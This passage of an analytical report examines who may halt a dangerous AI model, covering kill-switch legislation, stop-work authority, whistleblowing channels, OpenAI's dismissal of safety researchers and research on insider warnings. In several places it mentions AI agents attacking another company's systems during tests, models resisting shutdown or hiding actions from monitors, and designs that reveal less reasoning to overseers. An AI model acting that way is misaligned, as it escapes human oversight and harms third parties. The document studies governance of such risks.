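Suppose Larkfield's directors vote for the launch and also tell the chief executive not to switch the model off. If he ordered a shutdown anyway, the engineers might carry it out before they learned of the board's decision. He would risk criminal charges as well as dismissal and a lawsuit. A prosecutor could argue that he had caused damage "without authorization", although no court seems to have tested that theory against a serving chief executive.

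He still has some freedom to act in an emergency that the directors did not foresee. An older edition of the Restatement of Agency allows an agent who cannot reach the principal to do what reasonably seems necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the principal. If the model began breaking into other companies' computers at three in the morning, he could reasonably shut it down and tell the directors afterwards. This rule would not cover the biological danger, because the directors have already considered it and decided.

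He would be wise to settle this before the launch. The board could adopt a resolution that lets him suspend the model for 72 hours if he receives serious new evidence and requires the directors to meet within that time. Directors who are confident in their consultant would give up little by agreeing.

### What the shutdown bills would do

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to put in place, before training began, the ability to shut them down fully. Developers would also have had to take account of any disruption a shutdown might cause to critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

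The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a similar federal duty. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the model down. After a "covered incident", such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or unintentionally causing ten deaths, the homeland security secretary could order the company to act. The company would have to preserve the model's weights. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that officials would not have a switch of their own, so company staff would carry out the order.

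The bill would not help Larkfield's safety lead. It has no clause on employees, and an official could order a shutdown only after an incident. Her test results would not count because the bill excludes what happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes a similar gap in the case that prompted the bill. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to outside customers.

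One clause might protect a company's own stop-work rule. Covered incidents include interference with "a lawful instruction to shut down" a system, and the text does not say that the interference must come from the AI. If Larkfield had authorised the safety lead to stop a live model and a manager blocked her, she could argue that the manager had caused a covered incident. A court might disagree, because the drafters probably meant interference by the AI itself.

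In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop an attack. He also fears that companies would meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed arguably supports giving the power to people inside the company, who would notice a problem first. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November.

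Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several related proposals. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". An official could therefore act on the safety lead's results before anyone was hurt, if the danger seemed close enough. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until Congress had created a safety agency. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. This would give staff a strong reason to refuse a dangerous order but would not let anyone countermand it. Under all these proposals, the power to stop a model would stay with the company or the government.

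### Is it safer to stop?

The best reason to let insiders act first is that some harms happen before a committee can meet. A model that copies itself to outside computers, or a thief who downloads its weights, may within hours create a danger the company can no longer control. The engineer watching the system may be the only person who knows. If she stops a training run by mistake, the company loses some time and money but can restart the run the next day.

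Stopping a service that people depend on is different. Suppose 200 hospitals check prescriptions with an older Larkfield model that runs on the same servers as the new one. If the safety lead used her password, she would stop both. Pharmacists who rely on the checks might miss a dangerous dose that afternoon, while the attack she fears has a 5 per cent chance of ever happening. Vísir's *Vilja tryggja að hægt sé að óvirkja gervigreindina*, an Icelandic news report, observes that AI is entering critical infrastructure around the world with little thought about what happens if someone has to switch it off.

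Preparation can make a shutdown less harmful. If the hospitals had a backup, the safety lead's choice would be much easier. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider steps short of a full stop, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. TechTarget advises companies that buy AI services to plan for such interventions in their contracts. An offshore crew also has to stop a job in an orderly way, since abandoning a half-finished well could itself cause a disaster.

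Insiders could also abuse the power to stop a system. A rival's agent could use it to delay a launch, and an employee about to be dismissed could use it for revenge. Even if everyone is honest, a mistaken halt becomes more likely as more people gain the power to order one alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

### A temporary halt and a quick review

A company could keep most of the benefit of stop-work authority by making every halt short. Larkfield might let anyone who works on a model, including contractors, stop its training or release for up to five days. They would need evidence of imminent danger or of a test result above a limit the company had set beforehand. Halting a live service would also require an on-call executive's agreement, and staff would try a backup or an earlier version before shutting it down. Reviewers with no stake in the launch would then confirm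 or lift the halt and give written reasons. Larkfield could punish people for lying to obtain a halt, but not for honest mistakes.

Suppose the $1 billion delay would last 100 days, so each day costs $10 million and a five-day halt costs $50 million. At a 2 per cent risk, a full delay brings society a net gain of $1 billion, so the halt is worth its cost if the review has at least about a 5 per cent chance of turning a release into a delay. If the consultant is right that the risk is far below 1 per cent, the halt wastes $50 million, which is a substantial loss but one-twentieth of what an open-ended veto could cost.

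Who conducts the review matters more than its deadline. If the five directors who voted for the launch conduct it, they will probably lift the halt on the first day. A panel that included an outside biologist could examine why the safety lead and the consultant disagree about the safeguards, and five days might be enough to do so. Five days would not be enough to decide whether some future model can be controlled, so a temporary halt suits a specific finding better than a general fear about where AI is heading.

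Staff may also be afraid to use the power. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had authority to stop unsafe work, but nobody used it in time to prevent the explosion. An engineer whose shares depend on a launch for their value might hesitate for the same reasons that keep people from reporting. Regular drills would help, and so would managers thanking people for halts that turned out to be unnecessary.

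Larkfield would also have to decide what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company may challenge a shutdown order within 48 hours, but the order stays in effect in the meantime, and the challenge fails if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. Larkfield could adopt the same default for releases, so that managers couldn't end a halt by failing to convene the panel. For live services, it may be better for the halt to end if the reviewers miss their deadline, because each extra day without the service hurts patients and other users.

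## Do internal channels at AI companies work?

Insiders have less reason to go outside the company if it gives their warnings a fair hearing. An internal channel works if staff use it, their reports reach someone who can act on them and has no motive to ignore them, and nobody punishes them for reporting. Larkfield's channel partly worked, because the directors read the safety lead's results before they voted. But nobody independent checked whether the directors were right to reject her warning, and she could still lose her job for giving it.

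### What the companies have published

SB 53 has required large developers to provide an anonymous channel since January 2026, but outsiders know little about how these channels operate. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full, which it did after the press exposed its exit agreements. Google's and Meta's public codes of conduct also cover their AI staff. Anthropic described its channel in the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and xAI briefly mentioned whistleblowers in an August 2025 risk framework.

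| Company | What staff may report | Who receives the report | Anonymous? | Promised protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breaches of law or company policy | Managers, personnel or legal staff, or a hotline | Yes | No retaliation; staff may also contact government agencies |
| Anthropic | Breaches of its safety policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board if the report is about that officer | Yes | No retaliation |
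| Google DeepMind | Breaches of law or Google's code of conduct | Managers, personnel staff or a helpline | Yes | No retaliation |
| Meta | Breaches of law or Meta's code of conduct | Managers, personnel or legal staff, or a helpline | Yes | No retaliation |
| xAI | Imminent threats to public safety | Government agencies | Not stated | Whistleblower protection, without details |

Most of these documents invite reports about broken rules. Larkfield's safety lead thinks the launch is dangerous but lawful, so she might struggle to say which rule it breaks.

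The company also normally chooses who investigates. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, company co-founder Jared Kaplan, received complaints about a policy he administered himself. He may have been scrupulous, but an employee who thought the founders were moving too fast would have had to take that concern to one of them first.

None of the five companies appears to publish regular figures on how many reports it receives or what it does about them. Anthropic has admitted some lapses, such as finishing one set of safety tests three days late in 2024. In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises insiders, began campaigning for companies to publish their reporting policies, followed by evidence that the policies work.

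In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The grades cover many subjects besides whistleblowing and rely heavily on public documents, so an engineer can't use them to judge whether anyone will answer if she calls her company's hotline.

A staff survey would be better evidence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists two useful signs of a healthy company: staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and people use the internal channels. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code's chapter on safety, and Meta declined. But the code doesn't require companies to publish their survey results. A good survey would also report safety staff's answers separately, because company-wide results could hide the concerns of a small group of researchers.

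### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from House Democrats that Constantin describes. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The letter took this account from The New York Times, so it is a secondhand source. But NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

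Better monitoring might have prevented the attack. In late October OpenAI said that it had run its new monitors on a replay of the events and that they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI built them after the attack and knew what to look for, so the monitoring that the two employees wanted might have done worse. Still, if the account is right, the employees' warning correctly described the problem and reached the people in charge, but the tests went on. An anonymous hotline would not have helped, because the executives already knew.

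OpenAI has also acted on bad results from its own tests. According to AFP, it cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 after finding that the model often ignored instructions. The company's leaders accepted the evidence in that case, so we can learn little from it about what happens when they don't.

Known cases are also a poor sample. Journalists are unlikely to hear about it when a manager quietly delays a model because a colleague is worried, or when a researcher raises a concern, gets no answer and lets it drop.

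### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently.

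The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on "chain of thought", the reasoning steps a model writes out before answering. People can read these steps to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't, and the paper urged companies to preserve that ability. In the summer of 2026, some AI workers began discussing new model designs that would reason for longer and write out less of their reasoning.

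Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

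Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help read the records of the attack. They talked on OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside the company, Korbak complained that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically.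 About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Their accounts of what managers told them differ from what OpenAI has said since.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Using Signal was not approved, but it was not the only reason |
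| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem |

Wang says that OpenAI gave her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the company to remove that access when she no longer needed it. According to her account in Financial Express, the messages then appeared on her phone mixed with her own. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

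On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They denied leaking anything to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety assessors work inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion with other safety researchers. They also wanted clear written rules for talking to outside organisations, according to Zvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

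OpenAI answered the next day. In the statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. They denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising one. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

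### Which account is more likely?

Several points favour the researchers. They lost their jobs soon after arguing for more outside access and against a type of model design that their employer may have been using. OpenAI's public explanations poorly match the reasons the researchers say managers gave them. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), Koch and two other advocates for whistleblowers add that OpenAI had signed the White House Accord, which promises independent evaluation, only two days earlier.

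OpenAI's account is plausible too. Its model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and after a leak any company would question people who had been in private contact with the suspected source. OpenAI had also tolerated very blunt criticism. On 10 September Balesni wrote publicly that he worked at OpenAI and thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Wang had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement along with 1,385 others, who she guessed made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading AI companies. If OpenAI had wanted to punish people for their opinions, it could have punished many others.

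Because the messages were deleted, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether the researchers revealed a secret. All three researchers deny giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters. Balesni wrote that part of him wished the explanation was just a "badly executed investigation" after an exhausting summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

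Even a justified dismissal can frighten other people if they don't know what the offence was. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. If a colleague's unexplained dismissal cut the chance that each of Larkfield's eight safety staff would report a real danger from 20 to 2 per cent, the chance that at least one of them would report it would fall from 83 to 15 per cent. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing the rules requested in the letter, without revealing anything private.

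### What the inquiries may settle

In their letter of 29 October, House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and wanted answers by 13 November. They complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

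On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to NPR, the state accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified.

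The lawsuit could reveal internal documents, but it may not settle why the three researchers lost their jobs, because its two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, not retaliation. No court has ruled on either claim, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Nobody has publicly proved that the researchers gave away a secret, or that OpenAI dismissed them for their views. It is also unclear whether other employees broke the same rules and kept their jobs.

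### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He had earlier written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had sent it to some board members after a security incident. He says OpenAI formally warned him for sending it and mentioned the memo again when it dismissed him. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

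Aschenbrenner's case bears most directly on internal channels, because going to the board is supposed to be the safest route for an employee whose managers disagree. If his account is accurate, he went to the board and the company held it against him. Unlike the three researchers, he says that OpenAI told him which document was the problem, so people could argue about whether sharing it deserved dismissal.

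The executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adults, because she worried that the company could not reliably keep this content away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her over an accusation of discrimination, which she denies and which had nothing to do with product safety or confidential information. Her objections to adult mode should not have protected her if the accusation is true, but if it is false, it could have been a pretext for getting rid of a critic.

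The four researchers and the executive had all objected to something important, and OpenAI said it dismissed each of them for an offence separate from the objection. That pattern is suspicious, but raising objections is part of a safety employee's job, so almost any that OpenAI dismisses will have raised one recently. The pattern would be much stronger evidence of retaliation if OpenAI dismissed a higher share of the safety staff who objected than of those who didn't. Only OpenAI has the records to check this.

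### Why retaliation is hard to prove

An employee who suspects retaliation usually has to rely on indirect evidence. Courts look at how soon the dismissal followed the employee's warning, whether the employer changed its explanation, and whether it treated others who broke the same rule more leniently.

Comparing how a company treats employees who broke the same rule is often the best test of whether a dismissal was retaliation, though the employer controls most of the evidence. Suppose 200 people at Larkfield use disappearing messages against company policy, and 20 of them talk to outside safety organisations. If Larkfield checks only those 20 phones, it will catch only people who talk to outsiders. Each dismissal would rest on a real violation, even though 180 others did the same thing and kept their jobs.

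An employer may also have two motives at once. Suppose the safety lead reports her test results to the attorney general, and Larkfield then dismisses her for keeping a copy on her own laptop. A jury might think it 60 per cent likely that her report contributed to the dismissal, and also 60 per cent likely that Larkfield would have dismissed her for keeping the copy even if she had not reported. In many American retaliation cases, she would lose, because she would have to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not reported. Under California's whistleblower laws, she would win, because the burden would shift to Larkfield to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts attach no number to that standard, but 60 per cent is almost certainly too low.

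California's rule would help the three OpenAI researchers only if their disclosures were protected. Balesni's proposal to a board member and an executive might qualify for protection if it described a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Conversations with outsiders such as Greenblatt or METR would not qualify.

The confidentiality of personnel files is another obstacle. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and Zvi, who is mostly critical of the company, accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons for this. A company that publishes an accusation risks a defamation suit. California lets former employees inspect their own personnel files, but a company can usually withhold confidential legal advice, which may include much of an internal investigation. A lawsuit can make more information public, unless the parties settle first and agree to keep the terms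 secret.

Lawsuits are also slow enough to deter most AI researchers from giving a safety warning. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, lost his job in 2012 after reporting that colleagues had pressed him to skew his research. A jury found in his favour in 2017. In 2024 the Supreme Court agreed with him that a whistleblower under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. But in 2025, 13 years after he lost his job, an appeals court ordered a new trial because of a different fault in the jury's instructions.

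### Evidence from other companies

In business generally, more internal reporting seems to go along with fewer legal problems. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports from American public companies that used the same hotline provider. In a 2020 paper, they found that companies with more reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they did. In an earlier version of their results, companies whose use of the channel was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much companies typically differ) had about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20 per cent less in settlements.

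This correlation doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Managers who listen to their staff may receive more reports and also break fewer laws, in which case installing a hotline at a badly run company would achieve little. But the study is evidence against the common belief that many internal reports are a sign of a company in trouble. Larkfield's directors should worry more if their hotline receives very few reports than if it receives many.

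The finding may carry over only weakly to AI companies. Most hotline reports concern ordinary matters such as harassment, theft and conflicts of interest. Companies that use hotlines typically receive about 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees, so a company of Anthropic's size (5,300 staff) might expect about 80. Perhaps one or two would be about a catastrophic danger, and handling the ordinary reports well wouldn't show that the company could handle those. The study also measured success by lawsuits and fines, which might never follow from a danger that breaks no law. A catastrophe may happen once or not at all, so researchers can't compare rates across companies as they can with lawsuits.

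Estimates of how common retaliation is vary widely. In surveys of American workers by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a research group, 22 per cent of people who had reported misconduct said in 2013 that they had suffered retaliation, compared with 44 per cent in 2017 and 79 per cent in 2020. Part of the rise probably reflects changes in the survey or in what people count as retaliation, since employers are unlikely to have become so much worse in seven years. In a 2010 survey of federal employees, about a third of those identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them.

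Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied employees who had exposed large corporate frauds. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee was named, they were dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their job significantly changed. Their accusations were serious and became public, so their experience is closer to what Larkfield's safety lead might face than the experience of someone who reports minor misconduct, such as a padded expense claim. However, rival companies compete to hire AI researchers, which is an advantage most of these employees lacked.

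### Access to outside assessors

A company can make its internal channel more independent by letting staff talk to outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model designs, according to The Wall Street Journal. This gives Anthropic's researchers the kind of rule that Korbak and his colleagues wanted from OpenAI.

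OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including the safety organisations METR and Apollo Research. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, describes tight limits on their access. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

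Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This makes it harder for a company to bury bad news, but it does less for a frightened employee, who may have to tell her employer she wants to talk before she can say anything. Larkfield could avoid this problem by approving in advance all thirty people who saw the test results and letting the assessors keep the employees' names secret.

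## How reliable are insiders' warnings, and what do they achieve?

A manager, official or journalist who receives an insider's warning has to respond before knowing whether it is right. How much power insiders should have depends partly on how often their warnings are right and partly on what those warnings change.

### Why a warning can be worth checking even if it is probably wrong

Suppose that AI companies build 1,000 systems, of which 50 (5 per cent) are dangerous. Suppose also that insiders flag 80 per cent of the dangerous systems and 10 per cent of the 950 safe ones. They would then raise 40 correct flags and 95 false alarms, so only about 30 per cent of their 135 flags would be correct.

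These insiders have fairly good judgment. Most of their flags are wrong, but only because safe systems outnumber dangerous ones by nineteen to one. A flag still raises the chance that a system is dangerous from 5 per cent to 30 per cent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 per cent.

Suppose that stopping a system costs $1 billion, the same as the delay at Larkfield, and prevents whatever harm it would have done. An investigation costs $10 million. Investigators never mistake a safe system for a dangerous one, but they wrongly clear one dangerous system in ten, so they confirm 36 of the 40 dangerous systems. The table compares two ways of responding to the 135 flags.

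| Harm each dangerous system would do | Net gain from stopping all 135 | Net gain from investigating all 135 and stopping the 36 confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | −$55 billion | $35 billion |
| $10 billion | $265 billion | $323 billion |
| $100 billion | $3,865 billion | $3,563 billion |

In the first row, shutting down every flagged system would do more harm than good, but investigating every flag is clearly worthwhile. In the last row, it is better to stop every flagged system, because the four dangerous systems that investigators miss would do $400 billion of harm. Stopping them all becomes the better choice when each dangerous system would do more than about $24 billion of harm. The chief executive's compromise estimate at Larkfield was a 2 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster. That amounts to $2 billion of expected harm, so it belongs in the first row.

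The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 1 per cent of systems were dangerous, it would fall to about 7 per cent. If insiders flagged 20 per cent of safe systems instead of 10 per cent, it would fall to 17 per cent. The unilateralist's curse could lower it further. But if a second insider with the same record independently flagged the same system, the chance that it was dangerous would rise to 77 per cent.

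Nobody knows how often AI insiders' warnings are right. The closest evidence comes from fraud and workplace safety cases, where investigators can usually find out whether an accusation was true.

### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who exposed each one. In a 2007 version of the study, employees exposed 19 per cent of the frauds, industry regulators 16 per cent and the media 14 per cent. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35 per cent before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards.

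Employees therefore notice a good deal that official monitors miss. But the study can't show how often they raise false alarms, because it covers only frauds that came to light. It helps to estimate a figure like the 80 per cent in the example above, but not the 10 per cent.

The False Claims Act offers some evidence on whether rewarding insiders leads to false alarms. It lets a private person sue a company for cheating the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds they studied in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14 per cent in industries where such lawsuits are rare. They concluded that the rewards improved detection without increasing frivolous suits.

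Many of these lawsuits still fail. The Justice Department has historically joined fewer than one in four. That share is only a rough guide to how many accusations are true, because the department may turn down a sound case for lack of staff. But it suggests that people can find a system useful even if its accuracy is only 30 per cent.

### Fear, money and approval

More people speak up when they risk less by doing so, and at least some of the additional warnings are correct. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less painful. After the increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the workplace regulator, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect appeared mainly at companies where retaliation was more likely, judging by their weaker employee relations, internal controls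 and monitoring.

If all the extra complaints had been false alarms, the number of violations found should not have risen. The average complaint may still have become less accurate. Suppose that 100 complaints used to uncover 40 violations and 120 complaints now uncover 46. The success rate has fallen from 40 to 38 per cent, but inspectors have found six more violations. The extra false alarms are worth accepting when each complaint leads to an inspection, but less so if each complaint closes a factory.

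The finding only partly applies to AI companies. Unemployment benefits would replace a tiny fraction of the Larkfield safety lead's $600,000 salary, so a law would have to reduce her risk in some other way. Employees also face obstacles besides money. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees often don't know that a regulator has a whistleblowing programme, or doubt that it will investigate their tips.

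In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested in a laboratory how financial rewards and public opinion affect whistleblowing. Participants decided whether to report law-breaking that benefited their firm at the public's expense. Financial rewards made them significantly more likely to report and did not substantially weaken the influence of social approval. The prospect of public judgment encouraged reporting when the public knew about the harm but discouraged it when the public didn't.

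This suggests that the safety lead would find it hardest to speak up when few people understand the danger, which is when her warning would be most useful. Teaching the public what a dangerous test result looks like might therefore encourage insiders to speak up, as well as inform voters. But the participants were reporting a violation that had already happened, whereas the safety lead has to estimate the chance of an attack that may never come. The experiment can't show whether a reward would make her estimate less careful.

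### What the SEC pays for tips

The SEC runs one of the largest reward programmes. Someone who volunteers original information that leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. A year earlier it had awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The average award therefore fell from about $5.4 million to about $1.25 million.

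Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC's 2025 award total was the lowest since 2017, and that it then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Wang's (2026) *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* reports that by August, total payments were running slightly ahead of the year before, but the average award was at a historic low. One or two very large awards can change a year's total, so a few years of low totals don't prove that tips have become worse.

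There was about one award for every 560 tips in 2025, but that ratio doesn't measure how accurate the tips were. Cases take years, so most awards are for tips from earlier years, and a true tip earns nothing if the penalty is too small. Some tips also come from people with no inside knowledge. In fiscal 2024, two individuals sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips the agency received. An office that took reports about dangerous AI would need staff to sort quickly through a similar number.

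A reward scheme like this would do little for Larkfield's safety lead. She would get nothing if the launch were lawful, because there would be no penalty to share. If the launch violates SB 53, 30 per cent of the maximum $1 million penalty would be $300,000, less than a third of the value of the shares she would forfeit by leaving.

### Blake Lemoine's claim about LaMDA

Two well-known warnings from technology companies had very different results. In late 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing whether LaMDA, a system for generating conversation, produced discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe that it was sentient, that it had feelings and experiences of its own.

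In April 2022 Lemoine sent executives a document arguing his case. Google staff, including a vice-president, examined the claim and rejected it. He also tried to find LaMDA a lawyer and contacted staff of a congressional committee. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaching confidentiality, and he then told his story to The Washington Post and published a transcript. In July Google dismissed him, calling his claims "wholly unfounded".

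Most experts sided with Google. LaMDA had learned from a huge amount of human writing how to produce plausible replies, so it could be expected to describe feelings fluently whether or not it had any. Lemoine had also edited together several conversations, and one of his questions assumed that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. There is no agreed test for sentience, so nobody could prove him wrong, but his evidence would have looked much the same if LaMDA were not sentient.

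Lemoine's claim did Google little harm. The company spent some time on reviews and had a few weeks of awkward publicity, while Lemoine lost his job. If he had been able to switch LaMDA off on his own judgment, the same mistake could have done much more harm.

### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles about them in September. In one slide, the company's researchers had written that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the articles misrepresented small studies and that many girls found Instagram helpful. Later in September, it paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13.

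Haugen mainly accused the company of knowing more about these harms than it told the public. Outsiders could test that accusation by comparing the company's documents with its public statements, without settling how much harm Instagram does or trusting Haugen's opinion of it. Lemoine had asked people to accept his interpretation of a conversation, and anyone who read the transcript could reasonably interpret it differently.

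### How far did she contribute to the Meta settlement?

On 18 November 2021 a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people. The link with Haugen is fairly direct at this stage. In *AG Slatery Leads Nationwide Investigation Into Instagram's Impact on Young People* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2021), Herbert Slatery, who led the group, pointed to "Meta's own documents" and testimony in Congress. NDTV also linked the investigation to the newspaper reports. But 44 attorneys general had already asked Facebook that May to abandon its plan for a children's Instagram, so some states might have investigated anyway.

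Her part is harder to isolate after that, because the states sued in October 2023 and their lawyers could then obtain documents from Meta without a leak. In 2025 the court refused to dismiss key parts of the case, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Three years after filing, bipartisan trial begins against Meta for addictive features*, 2026). The trial opened on 18 August 2026.

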